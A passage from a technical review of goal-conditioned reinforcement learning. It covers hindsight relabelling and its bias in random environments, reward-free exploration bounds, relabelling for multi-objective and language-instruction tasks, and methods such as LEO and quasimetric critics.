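AdaGoal and DISCOVER both train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. AdaGoal picks the goal with the most disagreement, while DISCOVER adds a weighted disagreement term to the average value. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, AdaGoal chose distant goals immediately, DISCOVER mostly chose goals near the start, and SUN gradually chose more distant ones. Even the version of SUN with one goal per episode beat both, so most of SUN's advantage over AdaGoal seems to come from the score and its visit counts, with a further gain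 from dropping bad goals. In two grid worlds with unreachable areas, a score that included reachability selected unreachable goals about an eighth as often as novelty alone.

The comparison used AdaGoal's neural-network version, which lacks the original's explicit limit on travel time, and a version of DISCOVER that does not steer the agent towards a target. It therefore provides little evidence about which method is best when the targets are known. Coverage and entropy also measure where the agent went, but an agent may be unable to return on command to a place it has visited.

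Yang and colleagues acknowledge other limits of SUN. Visit counts are of little use when observations are images, since almost every image is new, and SUN can propose only goals that are already in the buffer. If the goal is the block's position and the arm has never touched the block, every candidate goal is the same. Adding the gripper's position to the goal would give SUN different goals to choose from, and some of the new gripper positions would bring the arm into contact with the block.

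### Reward-free exploration as a formal problem

Jin and colleagues ask how much an agent must explore if it will learn its task only afterwards. The environment has S states and A actions, episodes last H steps, and each step's reward will be between 0 and 1. In the first phase, the agent runs K episodes without any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from the recorded data alone. The policy's expected return is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the earlier results.

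The algorithm practises reaching every state as a goal. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses a standard learner to find policies that get there. It then runs policies chosen at random from this set, estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state, and uses those estimates to plan.

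Some states are too hard to reach for this to work, so the algorithm ignores any state that every policy reaches with probability below δ = ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and reaching one can add at most H to the return. Ignoring them therefore lowers the expected return by at most SH · H · δ = ε/2.

Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the number of exploration episodes is at most of order

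H⁵ S² A / ε².

Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least order H² S² A / ε² episodes. If the agent knows the reward in advance, order H² S A / ε² is enough, a factor of S fewer, because the agent only has to learn how good each action's outcomes are on average. Without the reward, it has to learn the probability of each of the S possible next states, since the reward might depend on any of them.

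The S² term grows quickly. Dividing each axis into ten cells, with two axes for the block and three for the gripper, gives 100,000 states before counting velocities. Halving the cell width multiplies S by 32 and S² by 1,024. The S² term is a worst case for noisy environments. In a deterministic simulator, trying each action once in each state would reveal every transition.

Reaching goals is also easier than maximising an arbitrary reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for N reward functions, and the amount of experience it needs grows in proportion to S log N. If every state is a possible goal, N equals S, so the amount grows like S log S instead of S².

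None of these bounds applies directly to a neural network controlling an arm. Positions are continuous, so S is infinite, and an algorithm that counts visits to exact states would almost never visit the same state twice. The learner has to generalise, so a proof needs an assumption about how states resemble one another. Some results replace S with the number of features, d. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), for example, proves a bound of order H⁵d²/ε², but it requires the transition probabilities to be a linear mixture of known components. It also cites a proof that if only the best Q-function is linear, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H. A neural network learns its features during training, and nothing ensures that the dynamics are linear in them. Jin and colleagues left function approximation as an open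 problem, and practical methods such as SUN use heuristics to practise many goals, without the guarantee.

### Telling an exploration failure from a learning failure

When an agent does badly in tests, either it never encountered the test goals or it encountered them but didn't learn to reach them. The achieved goals in the replay buffer help show which happened.

The first thing to measure is how far the achieved goal moved in each stored episode. If the block almost never moves by more than the tolerance, the problem is exploration, and more training on the same data won't solve it. This may not be visible in the success rate, because an idle arm sometimes succeeds by luck. Running a policy that does nothing shows how often that happens.

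If the block does move, the next step is to check whether it has ever been near the test goals. The program can take a few hundred test goals and look for a stored achieved goal within the tolerance of each. For pick-and-place, a histogram of block heights is enough to show whether the arm has ever lifted the block. If the block has never been near some of the test goals, the agent needs practice goals, easier starts or an intermediate goal such as touching the block.

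If the buffer covers the test goals, the most direct test is to reset the environment to the starting state of a recent episode and command a goal that the agent achieved later in that episode. The buffer contains a complete route to that goal, so repeated failure on such goals suggests a problem with the learning rule or a bug in the relabelling. In a noisy environment, goals that the agent has reached several times are better choices, since a single success may have been luck.

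Replay selection can help when the block moved in only a few stored episodes, but not when it never moved. If the block moved in 3% of 20,000 episodes, the agent has 600 useful examples, but about 97% of the relabelled transitions in a uniformly drawn batch come from episodes where the block stayed still. The sign of this imbalance is that a large share of hindsight goals were already satisfied before the action.

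## Finding where relabelling misleads the agent

Relabelling can mislead an agent even when it practises suitable goals and fills its buffer with useful attempts. Each relabelled transition has the correct reward for its new goal, but relabelling also determines which outcomes the critic is trained on for each goal. If that pairing is skewed, the critic's estimates of how often an action works will be wrong.

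### The condition for valid relabelling

Take all the replayed transitions in which the agent was in state s, took action a and now has g′ as its goal. Each next state should be as common among them as it is whenever the agent takes that action:

p_replay(s′ | s, a, g′) = p(s′ | s, a).

The program must choose g′ without using any information about s′ beyond what s and a already determine. A goal drawn at random meets this condition. Kaelbling's table also meets it, because it trains every transition on every goal, and the same should be true of the all-goals method of Matthews and colleagues. HER doesn't meet it in general, because it takes g′ from the states that followed the action.

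Random goals are safe but usually inefficient, because so few of them turn an attempt into a success.

### An action that jumps and freezes

Blier and Ollivier constructed an example in which HER fails badly. The example starts with any environment with finitely many states and adds an action that moves the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random, where it stays permanently. This jump is a poor way to reach any particular goal. But the landing state is the only goal the agent achieves in the rest of the episode, so "future" relabelling always gives the jump a hindsight goal that it reached.

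Suppose there are 10 possible landing states, the environment commands each of them equally often, and the relabelling ratio is 0.8:

| Goal attached to the replayed jump | Share of replayed jumps | Share of these that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The landing state, substituted in hindsight | 80% | 100% |
| The commanded goal | 20% | 10% |

For any given goal, 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 82% of the replayed jumps count as successes, but the true rate is 10%. At γ = 0.98, with a reward of 1 on arrival, the agent estimates the jump's value as 0.98 × 0.82 = 0.80, while a route that is certain to arrive in 15 steps has a value of 0.74. The agent therefore jumps and reaches its goal one time in ten, although the longer route would reach it every time.

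A low γ can make a gamble the right choice, as in batting the block, but here it doesn't. The jump's true value is 0.098, so the agent should jump only if the certain route takes at least 115 steps. With HER, the agent jumps whenever the certain route takes 11 steps or more.

These figures assume that the agent jumps equally often under every commanded goal, that the landing states are the only goals, that arrival ends the episode, and that a tabular critic fits the replayed data exactly. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the share of apparent successes stays at 82%. Relabelling less helps only partly. With a relabelling ratio of 0.5, the jump's estimated value is 0.54, which is below that of the 15-step route but still above that of any guaranteed route of 31 steps or more.

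Blier and Ollivier's first theorem shows that, in general, if HER's values converge in such an environment, it overestimates the value of the jump for every goal and from every state in which the agent isn't already stuck. (The informal proof sketch in their appendix swaps the probabilities of relabelling and not relabelling, but the equations are right.) In their experiment on a four-dimensional torus, a space that wraps around at its edges, HER failed to learn once they added the jump, while ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning still learned.

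### Why deterministic environments are safe

Blier and Ollivier's second theorem explains why HER works so well on the Fetch tasks. In a deterministic environment, s and a determine s′, so the hindsight goal adds no information about s′. The condition above then holds however the program picks the goal. They prove that the average HER update is a correct step towards the Bellman target, so the true values are stable under training. With finitely many states, the true values are the only stable ones.

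The theorem also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state, and that exploration gives every action a nonzero probability. These conditions ensure that the training data include every combination of state, action and goal, so that every error gets corrected. The first condition fails if a block can fall off the table and the agent can't retrieve it. The relabelled data would still be accurate, but the critic might never train on some combinations.

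Whether an environment counts as deterministic depends on what the agent observes. If the table's friction varies between episodes and the state doesn't include it, identical pushes have different results, and relabelling will favour pushes that happened to work. Exploration noise is harmless as long as the buffer stores the action the robot took. If it stores the intended action, before noise was added, the noise acts as randomness in the environment.

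### Correcting for luck

Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the problem as survivorship bias. If a random event can stop a robot from reaching g, the program picks g as a hindsight goal only in episodes where the event didn't happen. They derive how far this distorts the data. In simplified form,

p_replay(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a).

P(g | s′) is the probability that the program attaches goal g to the transition once the next state is known, and P(g | s, a) is the same probability before the next state is known. In the full version, both also depend on the goal the agent was pursuing and the number of steps left.

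In the jump example, P(g | s, a) is 0.1 by symmetry. If the agent landed on g, P(g | s′) is 0.82, so hits appear in replay at 8.2 times their true rate. If it landed elsewhere, P(g | s′) is 0.02, so misses appear at a fifth of their true rate. Dividing each transition's weight by the ratio P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a) restores 10% hits and 90% misses.

Applying this directly can fail because the weight becomes infinite when P(g | s′) is zero. USHER avoids this by mixing in goals drawn uniformly from the whole goal space. It learns the probabilities with an extra output on the critic network. It also gives the critic two goals, one that guides the policy and one that determines the reward.

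Very large weights would still make training erratic, so Schramm and colleagues clip them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. They found that c ≈ 0.3 worked best. A limit this tight leaves most of a severe bias in place. If the exact weights in the jump example were clipped to between 0.77 and 1.3, the apparent success rate would fall only from 82% to 73%. For most of their environments, they report that the bias from clipping is negligible when c is above 1, and they list c = 100 for one navigation task. The right setting therefore depends on how much luck the task involves.

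USHER's results fit the theory. In a grid world with a short route that often disabled the robot, HER took the short route, while USHER and ordinary Q-learning took the long, safe one. In a driving task, HER learned to run a red light and USHER learned to wait. A simulated robot throwing a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On the deterministic Fetch tasks, the two did equally well.

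Schramm and colleagues also tested USHER and HER on a wheeled robot, in a setting with a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. When it was blocked, USHER succeeded nearly every time in simulation and HER about half the time. On the physical robot, which replayed action sequences from the simulator, USHER reached 6 goals out of 10 and HER reached 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

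USHER's correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. It also assumes that the state contains everything that affects the next state. The throwing task broke this assumption because the program chose a random wind for each episode and the robot couldn't observe it. USHER still did better than HER on this task, but it underestimated its own returns.

Blier and Ollivier's own remedy, δ-DQN, does without hindsight goals. They shrink the tolerance ε to zero and scale the reward up to compensate, so that it becomes an infinitely narrow spike at the achieved goal. The program can then calculate the spike's average contribution exactly, without waiting for the agent to hit a target. With a table and uniformly drawn goals, each transition leads to two updates:

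q(s, a, φ(s)) ← q(s, a, φ(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η (γ max_{a′} q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)).

Here η is the learning rate and q is a density, which ranks actions for a given goal in the same order as their values. The first update raises q for the goal that state s achieves. The second passes value back from s′ for a goal g drawn independently of the transition, so the transition's random outcome can't affect which goal is chosen.

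δ-DQN learned the torus with the jump, and it also learned to reach with the Fetch arm. It failed at pushing, even though the arm often hit the cube by accident. Blier and Ollivier suggest two reasons. The network has to represent very high values near a goal and very low ones elsewhere, and the independently drawn goals make the updates noisy. For a largely deterministic robot task, HER is therefore the better choice despite its bias.

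Some other corrections are less well founded. According to Schramm and colleagues, ARCHER reduces the bias by giving hindsight and commanded goals different weights in the loss. But it gives all hindsight goals the same weight, whether the outcome was lucky or reliable. They believe the derivation of another method, BHER, is faulty because it assumes that the next state is independent of the hindsight goal.

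### Bias in multi-step targets

Targets that add up several recorded rewards introduce a different error, which appears even in a deterministic environment. An n-step target is

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1) r_n + γ^n Q(s_n, π(s_n, g), g),

where r₁ to r_n are the recorded rewards, recomputed for g, and s_n is the state after n steps. The recorded actions may have been aimed at another goal. Suppose an action leaves the block one good push away from g, but the agent then wanders for at least ten steps before the block gets there. With a reward of −1 per step off target, the action's true value is −1 if the current policy can make that push and the block then stays put. A ten-step target is −9.1 or lower, because it charges the action for the wandering.

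In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) split this error into two parts. "Shooting" bias builds up on the way to the goal, and "shifting" bias builds up at the goal itself, in tasks where the episode continues after arrival. The value at the goal should be zero if the agent can stay there, but recordings in which the block slides through the target and out again pull the estimate below zero, and the error then spreads back to earlier states. Wu and Chen limit shifting bias with a truncation technique.

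To reduce shooting bias, they train the critic towards the upper quantiles of the multi-step targets rather than their average. In a deterministic environment, a high target usually means that the recorded actions were better than those the current policy would have chosen, so the critic can learn from them early. Their method generally beat both HER and earlier multi-step methods, and remained stable with ten-step targets. But if outcomes are partly random, the highest targets may come from the luckiest attempts, and this correction could make hindsight bias worse.

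### Comparing predicted with actual success

Comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns, as suggested earlier for selection rules, can also reveal these errors if done separately for each action. In a simulator, the program can save a state, choose a goal without looking at any outcome, force one action and then follow the policy. Repeating this about 100 times with different random seeds gives an estimate of E[γ^T] to compare with the critic's prediction, which is 1 + (1 − γ)Q if the reward is −1 per step and arrival ends the episode.

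In the jump example, the critic predicts a return of 0.80 for jumping, but 100 trials would average about 0.10. For the first step of the certain route, both numbers are 0.74. Schramm and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns only from the starting state and only for the action the policy chose. Testing each action separately also exposes good actions that the policy wrongly ignores. This helps detect multi-step bias, which makes some actions look worse than they are.

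A gap alone doesn't prove hindsight bias, because using the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to make a critic's values too high anyway. Comparing actions helps separate the causes, since hindsight bias should be concentrated in actions with variable results. It should also shrink when the simulator's randomness is off or the relabelling ratio is lower. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, so the closest substitute is to group recent attempts by type of action. This test should use only the commanded goals, because including hindsight goals would introduce the same bias.

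### When the task is not a state to reach

A task such as "run fast without wasting energy" has neither the success predicate nor the mapping φ that HER needs. Every run satisfies it to some degree, so the program needs another way to decide which task an episode was good for.

Choosing the task with the highest reward doesn't work, because tasks can have different reward scales. Suppose the maximum reward is 100 on one task and 10 on another, and an episode would earn 91 on the first and 9 on the second. The rule would choose the first task, even though 91 may be a poor result there and 9 is close to the best possible on the second. It would assign most of the data to whichever task has the largest rewards.

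Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat the choice as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour what reward an agent was probably pursuing. For an episode τ and a task ψ, the probability is

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp( R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) ).

Here p(ψ) is how common the task is, R_ψ(τ) is the episode's total reward on it, and Z(ψ), the partition function, is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible episodes, weighted by how likely the environment makes them. Subtracting log Z corrects for some tasks giving higher rewards than others. If log Z is roughly the best achievable return, the example episode scores 91 − 100 = −9 on the first task and 9 − 10 = −1 on the second. If the tasks are equally common, the second is then about 3,000 times as likely as the first.

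Goal relabelling is a special case. If the reward is 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else, the formula gives all the probability to the episode's final state, as in HER's "final" strategy.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that relabelling in this way brings the collection of tasks and episodes at least as close to the ideal one as the original labels did. The improvement is larger when the inferred tasks differ more from the commanded ones, and it disappears once the policy is optimal. The proof covers only the data, so a network trained on it could still do worse.

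When the buffer holds single transitions, the method replaces the episode's total reward with the critic's value for s and a. This choice doesn't use s′, so if the critic is accurate, it meets the validity condition even in environments with random transitions, unlike HER. The program estimates Z from the other examples in the batch. The published pseudocode sets log Z to the average of the exponentials without taking the logarithm, which is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

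On six goal-reaching tasks, inverse relabelling learned at least as fast as HER's "final" and "future" strategies, random relabelling and no relabelling. On much sparser versions of two of them, it was the only method that learned. It also sped up learning on three sets of tasks that HER can't handle directly, such as walking with different weights on speed, posture and effort. When Eysenbach and colleagues added a constant to one task's reward and left out the partition function, the relabelling assigned too much of the data to that task and the resulting policy was poor.

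*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) uses a simpler approximation. The method scores each new episode on a random set of candidate tasks and chooses the task on which the episode ranks highest among recent episodes. In the paper's tests, this reached higher final performance than the baselines, in some cases with 20% of the interaction. A version that needs less computation compares the episode's return on each task with the critic's estimate for that task. Both versions score the episode by its outcome, so an episode that succeeded by luck can still score as well as one that succeeded by skill.

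### Preference Coverage Collapse

In multi-objective learning, the reward is a list of numbers, such as one for speed and one for saving energy. A preference w gives the objectives weights that add up to 1, and the agent tries to maximise the weighted sum. One policy has to serve every preference, much as a goal-conditioned policy serves every goal. Some researchers have therefore copied HER, replacing the preference given to the agent with the trade-off it achieved.

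The analogy fails because a behaviour can achieve a trade-off without being good for that preference. Suppose a hopping robot earns 3 points for speed and 1 for energy. Its achieved preference is (0.75, 0.25), under which it scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Another way of moving that earns 5 and 0 would score 3.75 under the same preference. When a block ends up at a position, that position is always reachable, but the robot's movement doesn't show how to satisfy its achieved preference.

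*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, September 2026) tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, usually with 16 random seeds per combination. Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations, helped one and had no clear effect on 16. Compared with the same agent without relabelling, the worst result was 4.0 standard deviations lower and the only gain was 1.0 standard deviation.

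Some of the harm in earlier versions came from an avoidable mistake in the usual formula, which sets negative rewards to zero before computing the achieved preference. Energy costs are always negative, so the relabelled preference never gave them any weight. Rescaling each objective removed the harm on one task with a four-legged robot, where the effect went from −1.41 standard deviations to +0.04. The figure of 19 comes from the corrected formula.

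The remaining harm arises because the critic trains on too narrow a range of preferences. Each relabelled transition is accurate, because the program can compute the weighted reward for any w. But a robot that keeps falling over achieves much the same trade-off every time, so the critic trains on a small part of the possible preferences and becomes unreliable elsewhere. Bonin and colleagues call this Preference Coverage Collapse. In the harmed combinations, performance dropped by more than 10% on an average of 69% of preferences.

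They tested several other explanations:

- Noisy labels don't account for it. Computing the achieved preference from all the rewards still to come, which is much less noisy, recovered only 7% of the loss. The critic's errors were also smaller on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations, so it was fitting the narrow data well.
- The design of the buffer doesn't either. Changing how the buffer stored, grouped or discarded transitions caused no detectable harm in 256 runs, though many of these comparisons were too imprecise to prove that there was no effect. Prioritised replay alone made little difference.
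- Early falls make the problem worse but don't create it. On a hopping task, turning off early termination reduced the harm from 2.9 standard deviations to 0.5. Two tasks that never end early were still among the worst affected.

Relabelling with uniformly random preferences did no detectable harm, which is what the coverage explanation predicts.

The repair is to mix the two preferences:

w_used = (1 − λ) w_requested + λ w_achieved.

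With λ fixed at 0.25, this restored 16 of the 19 combinations that relabelling had harmed and cut the share of badly served preferences from 69% to 6%. In the one combination where relabelling had helped, the gain grew from 1.0 to 2.4 standard deviations. One combination that relabelling hadn't affected got worse.

For most of the harmed combinations, "restored" means the agent did about as well as it would have without relabelling, so leaving relabelling out would be simpler. The main experiment also replaced every preference, whereas ordinary HER keeps the commanded goal on a fifth of its transitions at k = 4. Bonin and colleagues varied the share of relabelled transitions on only one combination. There, relabelling half did no harm, relabelling 75% lowered performance by 0.5 standard deviations, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5. The results are strong evidence against replacing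 every preference and weaker evidence against replacing some. They cover only simulated control tasks with two or three objectives.

### When the task is an instruction

Xu and colleagues note that most earlier work relabelled written instructions to enlarge fixed datasets, so that a policy could follow a wider range of instructions. When an instruction is relabelled, the recorded behaviour must satisfy the new one, and the environment must have been able to respond in the same way under it. The success must also not depend on luck or on information the agent couldn't have had.

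Relabelling can mislead the agent when the environment depends on the instruction. The position of a target doesn't affect how a block slides, but an instruction often comes with its own files, accounts or customer. Suppose an agent was supposed to process a refund but changed the delivery address instead. Relabelling the conversation with "change the address" produces a record that would be unlikely to occur under that instruction, because the customer in it asks for a refund.

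Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, avoid relying on the old record. BREW turns past attempts into written advice the agent can look up later, without retraining the model. When an attempt fails, a language model summarises it and writes a new task that the agent's behaviour would have solved. The agent then attempts the new task from the beginning, and a grader judges the result. About half of these new attempts succeed.

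The second attempt is new data, which takes more work to collect but removes most of the problem. The environment responds to the new instruction, and a lucky guess in the first attempt is unlikely to work again. A failed second attempt doesn't necessarily mean the rewritten task was a bad match, since the agent may have acted differently. The grader also has to judge tasks that nobody wrote in advance, so the first requirement still depends on the grader's accuracy.

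With BREW's best search method, adding relabelling changed success rates as follows:

| Benchmark | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer tasks), o3 | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.8% | 48.5% |

The gains are consistent but modest. The first gain is about 17 of 349 test tasks. Building the advice with relabelling also took about 40% more model calls, partly because the agent made extra attempts. A fairer comparison would give the version without relabelling the same number of extra attempts at ordinary tasks.

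Without a second attempt, relabelling can reinforce arithmetic errors. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a wrong derivation with the result it produced and treats it as a correct solution to a modified problem. This is valid if the model misread 17 × 3 + 4 as 17 × 3 + 5 and correctly worked out 56. But if the model wrote that 17 × 3 is 41, no change to the problem makes that step true, and training on it would teach the model a false multiplication.

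*RELACE* (2026) uses hindsight without counting any failure as a success. After an episode ends, it adds the final outcome to the model's prompt and measures how much this changes the probability of each action the agent took. This change is used to score each action in both successful and failed episodes. Because the actions and the episode's reward stay the same, the method doesn't need to find an instruction that a failed attempt satisfies.

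## Testing sample efficiency and generalisation to new goals

Relabelling reduces the number of environment steps an agent needs but adds computation, so whether a method looks efficient can depend on which of the two is measured. Neither measure shows whether the agent can reach goals it has never practised.

### Learning about all goals at once

Kaelbling's 1993 table updated every goal after every step, at a cost that grew with the number of goals. Matthews and colleagues do the same with a neural network and avoid most of that cost. An ordinary goal-conditioned critic takes a state and a goal and outputs one value per action. Their network, LEO (for "Learning Everything all at Once"), takes only the state and outputs a value for every action under every goal. For each goal g, the target is

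y_g = r_g + γ max_{a′} Q_g(s′, a′),

where r_g is the reward for g on reaching s′. As usual, the program drops the second term if s′ achieves g. A single pass through the network trains it on all the goals. The commanded goal doesn't appear in the update, and nobody has to choose a relabelling strategy.

With 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than training on one goal per transition. Copying each transition 512 times, once per goal, was 264 times slower than LEO. Matthews and colleagues found this too slow to train with, so they could not compare what the two approaches learn.

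LEO is weaker when the agent acts, because the agent needs values only for its commanded goal, but LEO has to compute them for all 512 goals and divides its capacity among them. A network that receives the goal as an input can use every layer for that goal. Matthews and colleagues call LEO's problem late fusion, because the program uses the goal only when it picks an output.

They tested LEO on CraftaxGC, their goal-conditioned version of Craftax. The game generates a new world for every episode, so each goal is a condition that a program can check, such as carrying five pieces of wood, rather than a particular state to return to. The simpler Craftax-Classic has 136 goals. The base learner, PQN, is a form of Q-learning that uses normalised layers instead of a target network.

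| Method | Craftax-Classic (136 goals) | Full Craftax (512 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, commanded goals only | Good, ahead of LEO | Poor |
| PQN, commanded goals only | Well behind PPO | Poor |
| PQN with HER | Ahead of LEO | Slightly better than PQN |
| LEO | Better than PQN | Much better than the three above |
| Dual LEO with PQN | Better than either of its parts | Better than LEO |
| Dual LEO with PPO | Best by a small margin | Best by a wide margin |

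The simple methods did well when there were few goals and most were easy. On random subsets of the 512 goals, PPO's average success fell steadily as the set grew, while LEO's levelled off once the set had more than about 150 goals. Even on the full game, LEO often did worse than the baselines on easy goals. HER may have been at a disadvantage there, because Matthews and colleagues chose its relabelling strategy on Craftax-Classic.

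Dual LEO trains a LEO network and an ordinary goal-conditioned network on the same experience. In the PQN version, the agent acts on a weighted average,

0.3 Q_LEO + 0.7 Q_goal.

Suppose the agent has never reached a hard goal when trying to. The goal-conditioned network gives every action a value near 0, while LEO, trained on data in which the goal was reached by accident, gives two actions values of 0.10 and 0.02. With weights of 0.7 on the goal-conditioned network and 0.3 on LEO, the averages are 0.030 and 0.006, so the first action ranks higher because of LEO's estimates. Later, the goal-conditioned network may have learned that the second action is better, with values of 0.6 and 0.8. The averages become 0.45 and 0.57, so the second action ranks higher even though LEO still favours the first. The PPO version instead adds a loss that pulls the PPO policy towards the action LEO rates highest.

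The results fit this account. After 50 million steps on Craftax-Classic, the goal-conditioned half was better at most goals with high success rates, but only the LEO half could reach the nine hardest of the goals that at least one half had reached. On full Craftax, Dual LEO with PQN still had a success rate of zero on more than half of the goals after a billion steps. It collected a piece of coal on command 57% of the time and reached the first dungeon level 20% of the time.

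Matthews and colleagues also adapted LEO to the JaxGCRL ant mazes, where a goal can be any point on the floor, by moving each goal to the nearest point on a grid. LEO did better than every baseline in the smaller maze, but in the larger one it did about as well as contrastive learning and SAC plus HER. Updating the actor for every goal also cut training speed by about 70%, so HER could run roughly three times as many steps in the same computing time. This makes HER the better choice in the larger maze unless steps are slow or difficult to collect. Dual LEO made no noticeable difference in the mazes, perhaps because the hard part is learning to walk, which is the same for every goal.

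### Nearby goals and new definitions of success

A goal can be new to an agent in at least four ways. It can lie between goals the agent has practised, or much farther away than any of them. The agent may be familiar with both the start and the goal but never have travelled from one to the other. The user can also change what counts as success.

HER suits the first case because hindsight relabelling also trains the agent on goals that lie between the commanded ones. The 50-bit puzzle described earlier is an extreme example, since almost every test string was new. The benefit does not extend to goals outside the range the agent has achieved.

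LEO has no output for a goal that isn't on its list, and listing a grid of goals helps only when goals have few dimensions. Suppose every point in a region 50 cm wide in each dimension must lie within 2.5 cm of a grid point, which uses up half of a 5 cm tolerance. The grid then needs 225 points in two dimensions, 5,832 in three, and about 244 million in six.

Generalising to new definitions of success requires relabelling that varies the definition, as Vélez García and colleagues do with random goal sets. LEO requires a new output and more training for each new condition.

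### Joining parts of different episodes

An agent trained on one episode from A to B and another from B to C has stitched them together if it can go from A to C. In a continuous environment, two episodes almost never pass through exactly the same state, so stitching also depends on treating similar states alike. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes exact stitching, where the two episodes share a waypoint, from generalised stitching, where they do not.

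Their environment is a grid in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. To test exact stitching, they train the agent to move all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, then test it on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, DQN with HER was nearly perfect in both training and testing. Two methods that don't bootstrap, contrastive learning and a version of C-learning, did far worse in testing than in training. DQN's test success fell as the number of boxes grew, and was zero with four.

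With several boxes, the safe route is to move every box to the adjacent quarter before moving any of them further. The agent's failures come from carrying one box ahead early, which spreads the boxes over the board in a way that never occurred in training and makes the critic's estimates unreliable. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such a test open, as opposed to a closed test, in which the agent has seen every state on the way to the goal.

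The results differed in their closed test, where one of three boxes always started on its target during training but none did during testing. The gap between training and test success was almost zero for DQN and small for contrastive learning and C-learning. Bootstrapping is therefore not necessary for stitching, although it helped in the harder test. Larger critics narrowed the gap for both kinds of method.

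The exception was a version of DQN trained on recorded returns without bootstrapping. It did badly, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues put down to poor exploration. Relabelling may also have contributed. Half of the hindsight goals were random states, which an episode usually never reaches, so the recorded return is 0. A bootstrapped critic can raise that value later, as in the 4-bit stitching example, but a critic trained on recorded returns learns to treat the goal as unreachable, even when it isn't. The experiment didn't vary the relabelling, so this explanation remains a guess.

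### Distant goals and critics shaped like distances

Practising reaching nearby goals should help an agent reach distant ones, because a long path consists of short ones. One way to use this structure is to build it into the critic.

Let C(s, g) be the lowest expected discounted cost of getting from s to g when each step costs 1. An agent can always go through a waypoint w first. If that takes T₁ steps, the whole trip costs C(s, w) + γ^T₁ C(w, g) when T₁ is fixed. The best route costs no more than this detour, and γ^T₁ is at most 1, so

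C(s, g) ≤ C(s, w) + C(w, g).

A function that obeys the triangle inequality but can give different values in the two directions is called a quasimetric. Costs must be allowed to differ in this way, since pushing a block off a table is much easier than getting it back.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the inequality for tasks like Fetch, where the episode continues after arrival. They then give the critic the form

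Q(s, a, g) = −[ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max_i (h_i(x) − h_i(y))₊ ].

Here x is a learned summary of the state and action, y is a learned summary of the state and goal, φ and h are small networks, and (·)₊ turns negative numbers into 0. Only the second term can change when x and y are swapped. The sum of the two terms obeys the triangle inequality between summaries, whatever the networks' weights are. But because y also depends on the current state, the critic's values can still break the inequality across different states.

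Liu and colleagues compared this design with five other critics on 12 Fetch and Shadow Hand tasks. All used DDPG with HER and about the same number of parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the critic's form. The new design learned at least as fast as the best alternative on every task. A critic with only the symmetric term learned faster than one with only the asymmetric term, but neither did as well as the critic with both.

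The triangle inequality also constrains distances to faraway goals, but discounting loosens the bound. At γ = 0.98, a 20-step trip has a discounted length of 16.6, so the bound for two such trips in a row is 33.2, while the true discounted length of 40 steps is 27.7. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) uses a distance based on the logarithm of the discounted probability of being at the goal. In a deterministic environment, this distance equals the number of steps times a constant, so the distances along a shortest route add up exactly.

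They prove that a policy which minimises such a distance can take the same action for a far goal as for a waypoint on the way there. If the policy acts optimally for every start and goal less than 3 units apart, it also does so for those up to 6 units apart, then up to 12, and so on without limit. They call this horizon generalisation.

The proof assumes that the policy is optimal on short trips everywhere, and poor performance in one stretch of corridor harms every route through it. Small errors also compound. If each short leg succeeds 95% of the time and the agent can't retry, a trip of eight legs succeeds only 66% of the time.

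Myers and colleagues report that existing quasimetric methods generalise to longer trips in high-dimensional tasks, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that in the box game a quasimetric critic learned more slowly than the ordinary contrastive one and had a wider gap between training and test success. They suspect that the asymmetric part hindered the critic there, because the agent can undo every move with the same effort. Building in a distance seems most promising when the task has one-way steps and the agent can practise short trips throughout the space.

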